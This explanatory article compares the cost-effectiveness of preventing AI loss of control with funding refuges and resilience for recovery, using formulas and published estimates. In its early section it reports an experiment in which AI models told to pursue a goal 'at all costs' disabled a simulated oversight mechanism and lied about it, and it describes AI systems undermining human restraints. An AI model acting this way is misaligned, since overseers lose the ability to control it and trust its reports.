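# Cost-effectiveness of recovery preparedness compared with preventing AI catastrophe

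## What is being compared, and how the comparison is calculated

People who want to limit the harm from an AI catastrophe can spend money on prevention or on recovery preparedness. *Prevention* spending lowers the chance of losing control of AI, chiefly through alignment research (making AI systems do what their developers and users intend) and governance (rules and agreements about how companies build and release those systems). *Recovery preparedness* is spending before a catastrophe that raises the chance that survivors rebuild or regain control afterwards. The cost-effectiveness of each is how much it improves the expected future per dollar spent.

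One example of prevention is an experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Researchers told AI models to achieve a goal "at all costs". Some models disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and, when confronted, made false statements about what they had done. Prevention money pays for tests like this and for attempts to train the behaviour away. One example of recovery preparedness is a refuge, a place stocked and staffed so that a small group survives a global catastrophe and can help rebuild. Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, mention a proposal for underground refuges that are isolated, self-sufficient and always crewed. Recovery money can also pay for resilience, the ability of the wider society to keep people alive and functioning through a shock, for instance by producing food without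 the electricity grid.

### Loss of control and what can follow it

Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". The previous edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), used the looser phrase "no clear path to regaining control", which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) keeps. The newer wording is more useful here because it separates cases that people could still reverse from cases they could not, whereas "no clear path" could describe any crisis whose outcome nobody can yet foresee. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, bases a scheme for emergency response on this distinction. Recovery preparedness has most to offer where regaining control is extremely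 costly but possible.

The definitions also differ in how control is lost. In an active loss of control, AI systems undermine the measures people use to restrain them. In a passive one, people hand over so many decisions that they can no longer take them back. Bengio and colleagues focus on the active kind, while the Singapore document covers both. The difference matters especially for refuges, because a passive loss may involve no distinct disaster that would prompt anyone to enter one.

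Three outcomes can follow, and people often run them together:

- **Reversible loss of control.** Humans survive and have a real chance of regaining control. This is also called a partial loss of control. It could still kill a great many people.
- **Permanent disempowerment with survivors.** Humans live on, perhaps in large numbers and even in comfort, but they have no real influence over where civilisation goes and no realistic way to get it back.
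- **Extinction.** Nobody is left.

*Total* loss of control is irreversible and includes both permanent disempowerment and extinction. Both outcomes are also *existential*, a term for human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A reversible loss of control is not existential if people actually recover from it.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, make much the same distinctions and add another endpoint, irreversible collapse, in which people survive but permanently lose the capacity to rebuild a viable civilisation. This comparison treats that as a failed recovery. They also point out that showing a loss is permanent takes more evidence than showing it is severe. If survivors have not recovered after fifty years, someone who calls the loss permanent still has to explain why every route to recovery is closed.

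A refuge can change the outcome of an AI catastrophe without producing a recovery. Suppose an AI system would have killed everyone, but a refuge keeps two hundred people alive, permanently under the AI's rule. The refuge has changed the outcome from extinction to permanent disempowerment. Whether that is worth much depends on one's values, and it is different from helping people regain control.

### The next dollar, and the units of risk

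A donor deciding where to send money needs to know *marginal* cost-effectiveness, which is what the next dollar achieves, rather than the average across a whole programme. The average is easier to estimate, but it nearly always overstates what the next dollar achieves. The forum post *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety* calculated an average by dividing a 10% chance of the research community averting disaster by the expected number of people in the field. A commenter objected that 500 people would surely have much more than half the chance of 1,000. In an invented example, 1,000 researchers give a 10% chance, so the average is 0.01% each. If the first 500 already give 7%, the other 500 add an average of only 0.006% each, and the next person to join adds even less.

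A common assumption about how fast the marginal effect falls is *logarithmic returns*, where each doubling of total spending buys the same benefit. If each doubling lowers risk by one percentage point, that reduction costs $100 million when total spending is already $100 million, and $800 million when it is already $800 million. The effect of the next dollar is therefore inversely proportional to the total already spent.

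Cotton-Barratt, in *Areas of endeavour*, gives a reason to expect this pattern. He considers a field of separate problems whose difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude, with hard problems no more valuable on average than easy ones. Such a field has about as many problems costing around $10 million as around $1 million, so solving the more expensive group yields roughly the same total benefit for ten times the money. He then tests this with a simple model of 100 problems, each 5% harder than the one before, with people working on all of them in parallel. Under logarithmic returns, effort would be half as productive after 2,000 units as after 1,000. In the model, productivity falls by a factor of about 1.4. With 200 problems, which cover a wider range of difficulty, it falls by a factor of 1.9, close to the predicted 2.

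He adds that the approximation can break down near the beginning or end of a field. This is a problem here because planning for what happens after a loss of control is a very young field. Also, half the money for a refuge may protect nobody. So for small recovery programmes, each additional dollar could well be worth more than the one before until some minimum is in place, after which the usual decline would begin. A field's neglect is a reason to hope for cheap gains in it, but doesn't establish that they exist.

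The gains are small, so they need small units. A *basis point* is 0.01%, as when a risk falls from 10% to 9.99%. A *microprobability* is one in a million, or 0.0001%, so a basis point is 100 microprobabilities. The decision analyst Ronald Howard coined the word, and *Micromorts* (2012) gives the example of a hang-gliding flight, which carries about an eight-in-a-million chance of death. With 8 billion people alive, one basis point of extinction risk corresponds to 800,000 expected deaths, and one microprobability to 8,000.

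In *How many EA 2021 $s would you trade off against a 0.01%*, Linch (2021) was comfortable with paying about $100 million to reduce existential risk by one basis point, given a solid estimate, but leaned against paying $1 billion. Linch later called the figures off-the-cuff and saw more reasons to raise them than to lower them. *Thresholds 1* collects answers from several people, which cluster around $1 billion per basis point, or $10 million per microprobability. These figures are what people think donors should be willing to pay, not estimates of what any programme delivers.

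*Thresholds 1* also notes that most respondents did not make clear whether they meant a basis point off the risk for the whole century or a basis point off the risk in every year of it. The two differ by a factor of about 100, because when the risks are small, taking a basis point off the yearly risk for a hundred years adds up to nearly a full percentage point. Any comparison between a refuge and a research grant therefore has to use the same period for both.

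### Deriving the comparison

Set the value of a future in which people never lose control of AI at 1. Let *p* be the probability of a loss of control over some fixed period, and let *L* be the expected fraction of the future's value that disappears if it happens. *L* can be below 1, because some losses are reversible and because survivors' lives may have value even without control. With no new programme, the expected value of the future is

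(1 − p) × 1 + p × (1 − L) = 1 − p·L

A prevention programme removes a fraction *δ* of the loss-of-control risk, so that p becomes p·(1 − δ). The expected value rises to 1 − p·(1 − δ)·L, and the gain is

**p·δ·L**

A recovery programme leaves p where it was and pays off only at the end of a chain:

- people lose control of AI (probability *p*);
- the loss is of the reversible kind (*a*, the share of loss-of-control risk that is reversible);
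- the preparation survives, so that the refuge still stands or the stores are still usable (*s*);
- given that it survives, it adds something to the chance of recovery (*r*);
- recovery is worth something (*g*, the value gained by recovering, as a fraction of an uninterrupted future).

Multiplying along the chain, the gain is

**p·a·s·r·g**

Each factor is conditional on the ones before it, so they can be multiplied even if they aren't independent. But each estimate must refer to the right situation. For example, s is the chance that a refuge survives a *reversible* loss of control. An estimate averaged over every kind of AI catastrophe would be too low, because it would include cases in which a vastly superior system hunts people down, which factor a has already excluded.

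Now divide each gain by what the programme costs, C_R for recovery and C_P for prevention. Recovery spending is better per dollar when

p·a·s·r·g / C_R > p·δ·L / C_P

and since p stands on both sides, it drops out:

**a·s·r·g / C_R > δ·L / C_P**

Two of these quantities, r and L, are easy to get wrong. The factor r is the *added* chance of recovery. If survivors would have had a 30% chance of regaining control anyway and preparation makes it 35%, r is 5%. The original 30% belongs in L. Let b be the chance of recovery without any programme, and suppose for simplicity that an unrecovered loss is worth nothing. Then L = 1 − a·b·g. Unless b is zero, an analyst who raises a because they think more of the risk is reversible must also lower L, or they will overvalue prevention. Greater reversibility therefore favours recovery spending in two ways, because preparation can help in more cases and a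 failure of prevention is less disastrous.

The other is g, along with the scale it is measured on. Everything above counts the whole future. A donor who counts only people alive today will get a different answer because, as a commenter wrote in reply to Linch, work on resilience and recovery may save far fewer than 8 billion of them. Many people whom prevention would have saved could die before any recovery begins.

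### What it means that p cancels

It is convenient that p cancels, because it is the number people disagree about most. Bengio and colleagues report that some experts find loss of control implausible, while others think it likely enough to deserve attention given how severe it could be. Because a higher p raises the value of both programmes by the same factor, a sceptic and a pessimist can still agree on how to divide a fixed AI budget between alignment research and refuges if they agree about a, s, r, g, δ and L.

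It still matters for whether to have an AI budget at all. If p is tiny, both programmes may lose to malaria nets. Even a large p doesn't settle that question by itself, as Thornley (2026) argues in *AI safety can be a Pascal's mugging even if p(doom) is high*. A Pascal's mugging is a case in which someone talks you into paying for a minute chance of an enormous payoff, and what decides whether AI safety work is one is how likely a person's action is to make a difference, which is a separate matter from how likely the disaster is. (He thinks that the chance of making a difference is respectable for many people in the field.)

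There are also cases in which p does not cancel.

**Preparation that helps in other disasters.** Food stores and backup power are also useful after a nuclear war or a severe solar storm. *No Place to Hide?*, a review of which places are most resilient to global catastrophes, covers nuclear war, asteroids and comets, volcanic eruptions, large cyberattacks, electromagnetic pulses, solar storms and pandemics, but not loss of control of AI. Geographic isolation, self-sufficiency (especially in food), good governance and decentralised systems recur as factors in resilience. The review also finds that no place is resilient against everything and that these factors conflict with each other, so preparing for one disaster only partly prepares a place for others.

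Let B be the gain from these other disasters. The recovery programme is then worth p·a·s·r·g + B, and dividing by p leaves a term B/p, which grows as p falls. Preparation therefore looks better compared with prevention when the chance of losing control of AI is lower. The table below uses invented numbers for two programmes of equal cost, with δ·L at 0.002, a·s·r·g at 0.001 and B at 0.0001. Gains are in basis points of the future's value.

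| Chance of losing control (p) | Prevention | Recovery, AI only | Recovery, with other disasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 10% | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 6 |

If only AI catastrophe is counted, prevention is twice as good as recovery preparedness in every row. When the other disasters are included, the two are equal at 10%, and recovery preparedness is better below that. Prevention can also have side benefits. For example, rules written to prevent loss of control might also make deliberate misuse harder. A full comparison would therefore include a B for prevention too.

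When two programmes target different catastrophes, such as AI and nuclear winter, the comparison includes the probability of each, and neither cancels out. The best-known published models compare AI safety with preparation for nuclear winter or grid failure, so their results depend heavily on how likely the modellers think each disaster is. Readers cannot simply apply these results to recovery from an AI catastrophe.

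**Prevention measured in absolute terms.** Suppose an analyst estimates that a research programme reduces the risk by 10 basis points. Its gain is then 0.001 × L whatever p is, while the gain from recovery still grows with p, so a higher p now favours recovery. This can be an artefact. The analyst had some p in mind, perhaps without stating it, and combining the estimate with a different p changes the programme's assumed effectiveness. Ten basis points is 1% of the risk if p is 10%, but 0.2% if p is 50%. It is safer to convert the estimate to a fraction of the risk, using the analyst's own p.

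Even when p cancels out of the comparison, people's reasons for believing in a high or low p also affect their estimates of the other inputs. Someone who puts p at 80% probably thinks that alignment is very hard, which lowers δ, and that the systems in question will be very powerful, which lowers a. Two people who disagree about p will therefore often disagree about the comparison too, because they use different values for the other inputs.

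### Splitting existential risk into catastrophe and recovery

Sienicki and Sienicki do similar bookkeeping with probabilities alone. Let C be an AI-caused catastrophe on the scale of civilisation, and let E be any of their three permanent endpoints: extinction, irreversible collapse or permanent disempowerment. Write p_cat for the probability of C, and Q_cat for the probability of avoiding all three endpoints given that C has happened. Then

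**P(E) = p_cat × (1 − Q_cat) + P(E without C)**

This identity follows from the multiplication rule of probability and does not assume independence. If p_cat is 10%, Q_cat is 50%, and the chance of reaching a permanent endpoint without a catastrophe first is 2%, total existential risk is 5% + 2% = 7%. Preparation that raises Q_cat by one percentage point reduces the total by 10 basis points, while prevention that cuts p_cat by a hundredth, from 10% to 9.9%, reduces it by 5.

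The last term covers gradual disempowerment, in which humans slowly hand over control to AI without any disaster. Refuges and food stores do almost nothing against this, but governance might help. A comparison that omits the term therefore undervalues prevention, and one focused on refuges could easily omit it.

The identity and the comparison formula match only roughly. The product a·s·r corresponds to the rise in Q_cat, and δ to the relative fall in p_cat. But C could occur without a loss of control, as in a pandemic that someone engineers with AI's help, and a quiet handover is a loss of control that doesn't involve C. The identity also counts only permanent endpoints, so it assigns no loss to a catastrophe that people recover from. A world that regains control after losing most of its population has avoided E, so the identity ignores that great loss, whereas in the formula g can be less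 than 1.

### Why each programme lowers the other's value

A refuge is worth having only if prevention fails, and a failure of prevention costs less if people can recover from it. So each programme eats into the value of the other. Write K for a·s·r·g. With both in place, the expected loss that remains is

p·(1 − δ)·(L − K)

and the joint gain is p·(δ·L + K − δ·K). The last term, δ·K, is the overlap. Suppose p is 10%, L is 1, prevention halves the risk and K is 0.1. Prevention alone gains 5% of the future's value and recovery alone gains 1%, but together they gain 5.5%. For small programmes the overlap hardly matters. If prevention removes 1% of the risk and K is 0.01, the two gains of 0.1% add up to 0.199% instead of 0.2%. A foundation with a few million dollars can ignore this. A government that plans to cut the risk by half should not value its refuges as if it had done nothing else.

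That calculation assumes that prevention reduces all kinds of catastrophe by the same proportion, but Sienicki and Sienicki observe that an intervention can remove the more recoverable ones first. If half of the 10% chance of catastrophe from above is recoverable, and prevention removes three percentage points of the recoverable kind and one of the other, a 6% chance remains, of which two percentage points are recoverable. Existential risk through catastrophe has fallen from 5% to 4%, but Q_cat has dropped from 50% to 33%, so someone looking only at Q_cat would conclude that things had got worse. The refuge has lost 60% of the cases in which it could help, although prevention removed only 40% of the catastrophes. Prevention is also worth less here than p·δ·L, because most of what it removed was the milder kind. There is some reason to expect this pattern, because the AI systems that are easiest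 to catch before they do harm are plausibly the less capable ones, which people could also most easily beat afterwards.

Recovery preparedness can also raise the chance of stopping an AI system early. Gruetzemacher thinks a society that could feed itself through a blackout is more likely to order a drastic shutdown in time. The product a·s·r·g does not include this benefit.

### Prevention, response and resilience

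Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg place these two kinds of spending in a longer sequence. Humanity, on their account, has three layers of defence against extinction. *Prevention* keeps a catastrophe from starting. *Response* keeps it from becoming global. *Resilience* keeps a global catastrophe from killing everyone or preventing a long-term recovery. (Their resilience is broader than the sense used above and takes in refuges.) A threat has to get through all the layers, so

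P(extinction) = P(it starts) × P(it becomes global, given that it starts) × P(extinction, given that it is global)

This comparison has two categories, prevention and recovery preparedness, and response can fall into either. For example, a plan to cut off an AI system's data centres counts as prevention if it is for use before humans lose control of the system, and as recovery preparedness if it is drawn up in advance for use afterwards.

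Because the probabilities multiply, halving any one of them halves the risk of extinction. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues conclude that one should compare relative changes, asking which layer's probability a given budget can halve the most times. The comparison formula above is consistent with this. Dividing both sides by L gives (K/L)/C_R > δ/C_P, where the left side is the fraction by which preparation reduces the loss from a failure, per dollar, and the right side is the fraction by which prevention reduces the chance of a failure, per dollar. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues add that a probability close to 100% may be much harder to halve than a smaller one. The first halving may therefore be hard for prevention if loss of control is nearly certain, and for recovery if a loss of control would nearly always be total.

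Cotton-Barratt and colleagues' best-known conclusion is that it is usually best to spend significantly on all three layers. Because returns diminish, once the cheap improvements in one layer are gone, the next dollar does as much good in another. This argument applies to large budgets. They note that a smaller budget may run out before the layers reach that point, in which case it should all go to the best layer. So "fund both" may be sound advice for the world as a whole but not for a single donor, who should look at what everyone else is already funding and give to whichever side the next dollar would help more. They also leave out interactions between layers, including the overlap worked out above, and they deal only with extinction, so their product does not cover permanent disempowerment with survivors.

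One of their worked examples is an AI system that improves itself unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its objectives. At the resilience layer they class this as an *agency risk*, meaning that a deliberate actor is trying to reach everybody. Unlike an asteroid, such an actor can anticipate a survival plan and work against it, so an estimate of s from a refuge built for asteroid winters or pandemics may be far too high for one meant to outlast an AI system.

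## What spending on alignment and governance is estimated to achieve

For prevention, the comparison depends on δ/C_P, the fraction of loss-of-control risk that a dollar removes. The fullest public attempt to estimate this fraction is based on counting researchers. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey, both then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, built the part about researchers. The Oxford Prioritisation Project had its own model for judging donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organisation. *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) combined this work and updated several of the numbers. It describes the earlier work as unpublished, but also as the only credible public model of how AI safety work affects the far future.

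### The researcher model

Suppose that 500 people are working on AI safety by the time anyone builds a dangerous system, and that doubling all their work would avert 3% of the bad scenarios. The extra 500 researchers then avert 0.006% each on average. Under logarithmic returns the first of them does more than the average, by a factor of 1/ln 2, or about 1.4. Someone who joins now may also draw others in, and the model has each new researcher adding 2.3 people to the eventual field. A career costs about $6 million. Multiplying the means gives

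**3% / 500 × 1.4 × 2.3 / $6,000,000 ≈ 3 × 10⁻¹¹**

This is the model's estimate of δ/C_P. At that rate, spending $300 million removes about 1% of the risk. Five hundred careers at $6 million each cost $3 billion, the total spending at which Denkenberger and colleagues state their result.

Converting this to the value of the future requires a probability of AI catastrophe, which they estimate in two ways. The first multiplies a 16% total existential risk over the next hundred years by AI's 26% share of it, which gives about 4%. The second is a direct estimate of 8%. Giving the first estimate two-thirds of the weight yields about 5.4%. They treat an AI catastrophe as extinction or a permanent loss of potential, so L is 1, and a dollar buys about 1.7 × 10⁻¹² of the future's value. A basis point of that value therefore costs about $57 million.

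The estimate has a wide range. From the 5th to the 95th percentile, an extra dollar at the $3 billion margin gains between 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ and 1 × 10⁻¹¹ of the future's value, so a basis point costs between $10 million and $5 billion. The midpoint on a logarithmic scale is about $220 million. Multiplying the means gives a lower cost because a few very favourable draws pull the means up.

Denkenberger and colleagues estimate a cost of $16 to $12,000 per expected life saved, counting only people alive at the time and assuming that a catastrophe would kill 9 billion. They compare this with $900 to $7,000 for the global health programmes that the charity evaluator GiveWell assesses.

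### Which inputs are guesses

Nearly all of these estimates are guesses, but some are worse than others. The cost of a career, estimated at $3 million to $10 million, is at least tied to salaries and overheads that somebody could look up.

The 3% figure is the weakest input, and nobody has data on it. Its range is 0.1% to 10%, and because the distribution is skewed, the median is only 1%. Using the median instead would reduce the result to a third.

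The spillover factor, with a range of 0.75 to 5, is also a guess. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that the people a new researcher draws in must be paid too, but the model includes only the first researcher's cost. If each newcomer costs as much as the first, the factor of 2.3 cancels out.

The model's forecast for the size of the field has a 95th percentile of 1,000 researchers, but a few thousand people now work on AI risk. With 3,000 researchers and everything else unchanged, the result falls by a factor of six, to about 5 × 10⁻¹². Combining the larger field with the median of 1% and the full cost of the followers, none of which is an extreme change, gives about 8 × 10⁻¹³, a fortieth of the headline number.

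The model also leaves out the possibility that safety work does harm. NunoSempere (2026), in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*, takes this possibility seriously because people close to the AI safety community were involved in creating DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and because the community may have encouraged less scrupulous developers by drawing attention to how powerful AI could become. He thinks technical research is relatively harmless, and that it may be too late for more attention to do much damage. Denkenberger and colleagues set harmful effects aside because they could arise on either side of their comparison. That is reasonable when estimating a ratio, but an estimate of δ itself should probably be lowered to account for them.

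### Other yardsticks in the same units

In an old essay commissioned by the charity analysts SoGive, NunoSempere considers the whole community instead of one researcher, and guesses that it has reduced existential risk by between 0.01% and 2% in total. He divides the community's cost so far by that reduction, assuming 300 to 10,000 people who each cost $70,000 to $150,000 a year and have worked for three to seven years. This gives a cost of $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point of risk reduction, with a median of $27 million. SoGive's editors disagreed with several inputs, suspecting that the community was smaller and had achieved more, but also that each person cost more.

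This is an average over past work, so for the reasons given earlier it probably overstates what the next dollar would achieve. The result also depends heavily on the method of averaging. The mean cost per basis point in his simulation is $94 billion, because in some runs the community achieved almost nothing, which made the cost per basis point enormous. Averaging basis points per dollar instead, which is the right quantity for expected benefit, gives the equivalent of about $7 million per basis point.

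Other figures are *bars*, the prices below which a funder should be willing to fund a project. The $100 million to $1 billion that Linch and others suggested is one example. For an ambitious bar, NunoSempere imagines that funders spend everything they have, $3 billion to $15 billion, and reduce a risk of 7% to 30% to zero. That comes to about $5.4 million per basis point, and he would enthusiastically fund anything cheaper. For a ceiling, he imagines a project that employs 10 million to 100 million people for decades and reduces the risk from 100% to zero. That comes to about $3 billion per basis point, and he would reject anything more expensive.

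Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, uses malaria nets as a benchmark for projects that reduce existential risk. If only people living in the next 120 to 180 years count, a project must reduce the risk by more than about 1.5 basis points per billion dollars to be ten times as cost-effective as the nets. That means it must cost less than about $667 million per basis point. NunoSempere also quotes the default settings of a Rethink Priorities model, in which $8 billion to $20 billion reduces existential risk by 0.6%. He converts this to between $1.6 million and $4 million per basis point, but 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the correct range is $133 million to $333 million per basis point.

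| Figure | Cost per basis point | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Denkenberger and colleagues, means multiplied | $57 million | Estimate, next dollar |
| Denkenberger and colleagues, 5th to 95th percentile | $10 million to $5 billion | Estimate, next dollar |
| NunoSempere, AI safety community | $1.8 million to $1.25 billion | Estimate, average so far |
| NunoSempere, ambitious bar | $5.4 million | Bar |
| Rethink Priorities, ten times malaria nets | $667 million | Bar |
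| NunoSempere, ceiling | $3 billion | Bar |

The two sets of estimates overlap heavily, but this is weak evidence that they are accurate. Both come from dividing a guess about what a whole field can achieve by headcount and salaries, so a shared error in the guess would skew both.

### Governance and field-building

The researcher model barely covers governance, and all the figures for governance and advocacy rest on judgement alone. NunoSempere explains that better evidence is hard to get because nobody can run a randomised trial on whether the world ends. A trial could in principle measure an earlier outcome, such as whether lobbying gets laws passed, but there are too few cases to learn much from. He thinks GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, might be easy to model because it explains clearly how its work is supposed to have an effect, but he doesn't give a number.

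Field-building is slightly easier to evaluate. A fellowship that trains researchers could compare the careers of applicants who just got in with those of applicants who just missed out. That would help replace the guess about spillover, though not the 3%. NunoSempere judges that MATS, a programme that pairs new researchers with mentors, is probably at least as cost-effective as the community's average, because it selects strongly for talent. His argument is plausible, but he has not measured the programme's cost-effectiveness.

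To match the researcher model's 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per dollar, a $1 billion advocacy campaign would have to remove about 3% of the risk. It could do this by raising the chance of passing some law by ten percentage points, if that law removed about a third of the risk. The campaign is the better choice for a reader who finds both numbers believable, at least on the model's original inputs. If any law likely to pass would remove only 3% of the risk, the campaign would have to raise the chance of passing it from zero to near certainty.

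### How much society should be willing to pay

Whether a basis point is worth $1 billion is a different question from what it costs. NunoSempere illustrates this with headphones. He estimated that a good pair was worth at least $6,000 to him, but paying that much would have been silly when he could buy excellent ones for under $500. He suspects that donors have made this mistake with existential risk. Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, once valued saving the world at $200 trillion, or $20 billion per basis point. Paying that much may be sensible if the aim is to beat global health charities, but a donor with a limited budget for existential risk should expect to pay far less per basis point.

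*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) applies economists' standard method for valuing reductions in the risk of death to AI. American government agencies value a life at around $10 million, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than GDP per person (about $85,000). If the danger falls within the next 10 to 20 years, this comes to 5–10% of income each year. That figure doesn't account for how effective the spending would be, and it excludes any value placed on future generations.

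Jones then accounts for how effectively spending reduces the risk. His baseline assumes a 1% extinction risk, half of which no amount of money can remove, and that spending one full year's GDP would remove half of the rest. Under these assumptions, the optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Across 10 million simulations with varied inputs, the optimal share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of the runs, where the risk was very small or very hard to reduce.

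However, the baseline result doesn't fit Jones's own valuations. He values removing all the removable risk at 60% of one year's GDP, but spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 158% of a year's GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk. His equation probably counts the risk reduction from ten years of spending but only one year of lost consumption. If it included the other nine years, the first dollar would buy only about 40 cents' worth of safety, and the best baseline spending would be zero. This doesn't affect the $100,000 per person figure, but the shares of GDP recommended in the March 2025 version look much too high for the effectiveness he assumes.

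That effectiveness is itself a guess, but it is broadly compatible with the researcher model. American GDP is about $29 trillion, so removing a quarter of the risk for that sum averages roughly 9 × 10⁻¹⁵ of the risk per dollar, nearly 4,000 times less than in the researcher model. The figures differ because Jones averages over trillions of dollars, while the researcher model is about the next dollar after the first $3 billion. Going from $3 billion to $29 trillion takes about 13 doublings. If each averts 3% of the remaining bad scenarios, together they avert about a third, compared with Jones's quarter.

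A high willingness to pay is therefore a reason for a government to look for ways of reducing the risk, but it isn't evidence that any particular one works. Nor is it a reason to prefer prevention to recovery, since avoiding a given loss is worth the same whichever programme does it.

### What funders spend now

The effect of an additional dollar also depends on how much others are spending, and philanthropic budgets are growing quickly. The technical AI safety team at Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, gave about $140 million in 2025, and the organization's total AI safety giving was on course to more than double in 2026. The other large funders are also expanding.

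| Funder | 2026 figure | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | At least $280 million | The technical team's 2025 total, doubled |
| Longview Philanthropy | About $177 million by June | Includes money that other donors give on its advice |
| Macroscopic Ventures | Up to $100 million | Also supports other causes |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $20 million to $40 million | Mostly for AI risk |
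| OpenAI Foundation | $1 billion planned | Covers all its causes |

Excluding the last row, the total is roughly $500 million to $800 million for the year, assuming Longview's second-half figure is between zero and its first-half figure. The OpenAI Foundation could bring the total above $1 billion. But AI resilience is only one of its three initial priority programmes, alongside areas such as curing diseases, so most of its budget may be unrelated to loss of control.

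Adding a funder's budget to the budgets of the groups it funds can count the same money twice. For example, Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, according to Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*. Lightcone Commons, a new fund with about $20 million for its first round, also draws on donors behind the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Coefficient Giving.

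The philanthropic total is a lower bound on prevention spending because it excludes government institutes and the laboratories' own safety teams. The laboratories' spending is hard to count because alignment work can also be product development. Training a model to follow instructions reliably, for example, also helps make a product people will buy, so a firm can report a large or a small safety budget depending on how much of this work it counts as safety.

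Much more money may be coming. According to Stan, Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, projected that wealth from AI companies would add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy across all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI went public. If 5% of that went to AI safety, it would amount to $2 billion a year. Anthropic has since listed its shares, but the money could also disappear. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, Chen (2026) asks how likely it is that the leading AI companies lose some 80% of their value within two years. One commenter passed on an estimate of 10% from Anthropic's model Claude, but would have guessed higher. Chen also suspects that several of the older funders depend on AI valuations too.

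### Whether research can absorb billions

Some advocates of political spending argue that research cannot absorb money on this scale. The field has a few thousand people and perhaps 30 to 60 grantmakers, while mass media, lobbying and election campaigns already have the staff and suppliers to spend billions. Barack Obama's 2012 campaign spent $1.1 billion. These advocates also argue that AI companies can ignore technical advances until a law requires them, so research funding does little without political funding.

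The evidence on grantmaking only partly supports this. Only three investigators handled Coefficient's $140 million of technical grants, and one of its grantmakers wrote that a lack of staff time often held the team back. But he also wrote that the team roughly tripled its grants when it tripled in size, and he thought the spread of impact per dollar had stayed about the same. If he's right, there were plenty of projects worth funding but too few people to assess them. This is an insider's impression, though, and nobody has measured the impact of those grants.

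The field could also spend more by raising salaries. Senior machine-learning researchers at the large companies commonly earn $500,000 to $1 million a year, so hiring a thousand of them would cost up to $1 billion annually. At $1 million a year, a twenty-year career would cost $20 million rather than $6 million, which would cut the researcher model's result by a factor of more than three unless the new recruits were correspondingly better. A shortage of people therefore raises the cost in δ/C_P long before the field becomes unable to spend more money.

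AI systems could also do some of the research. In Forethought's podcast episode *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor discuss why it could be valuable to spend philanthropic money on AI labour while AI is rapidly improving itself. A foundation can buy almost any amount of computing power, but how much this improves safety depends on whether people can check the AI systems' work. The researcher model counts careers, so it doesn't account for this.

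The claim that governance can absorb billions applies to campaigning. Policy research is funded in much smaller amounts. For example, Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a 2026 call for proposals run with Macroscopic Ventures, offered about $10 million in total, with most grants between $100,000 and $2 million.

Political campaigning over AI attracted a lot of money in 2026, a surge that *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported three weeks before the American midterm elections. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes AI regulation, had started with more than $100 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) found that it had received no new donations in the latest quarter, while pro-safety groups had become a major source of funds. Advocacy is therefore less neglected than it was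 when people first argued for it, and the next dollar there should achieve less. It may also prompt an industry that feels threatened to spend more in the next election, whereas a new result in alignment research doesn't lead anyone to fund a refutation.

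## What refuges and resilience cost, and what they are estimated to achieve

Recovery preparedness funding can go to refuges, which protect a few people as fully as possible, or to society-wide resilience, which improves billions of people's chances of having food and water during a disaster but doesn't make anyone safe. Because refuges protect so few people, they tend to compare poorly on cost per life saved. In *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, Beckstead (2015) found their cost per life saved unimpressive but allowed that their cost per future generation might be impressive. The useful measure for a refuge is how much it reduces existential risk per dollar, and the same measure works for resilience if a famine could lead to permanent collapse.

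### The price of a refuge

Ulrik Horn, who has spent several years working on shelters against biological disasters, estimated that a purpose-built bunker would cost $200 million to $20 billion, including about 20 years of operation. A team of people from varied backgrounds first specified an "ultimate bunker", and Horn then used reference-class forecasting, which bases the estimate on what similar finished projects actually cost, overruns included, rather than on adding up the parts of the new project. When he gave the figure, he had not published the projects he used for comparison because he preferred to share unpolished work privately, so most readers cannot judge how good the comparison is.

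The highest cost in the range is a hundred times the lowest, partly because some basic design questions are unsettled. A bunker near a reliable hydroelectric plant is much cheaper than one with its own small nuclear reactor, and filtering large volumes of air could take a lot of power. Protecting the air intakes from attackers could be extremely expensive. The crew would also have to do all maintenance from the inside, including changing contaminated filters.

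Estimates have tended to rise as people thought about such details. Horn recalls an earlier estimate of $100 million to $300 million. Another participant in the same online discussions of refuges started at $100 million a year, then decided that even a minimal version would cost over $1 billion, mostly for digging and nuclear power plants. Horn thinks $10 billion would very probably be enough to get a bunker built. Finding out whether it would work is harder. *Bioweapons shelter project launch* points out that nobody can test a refuge under the conditions of a real extinction-level catastrophe.

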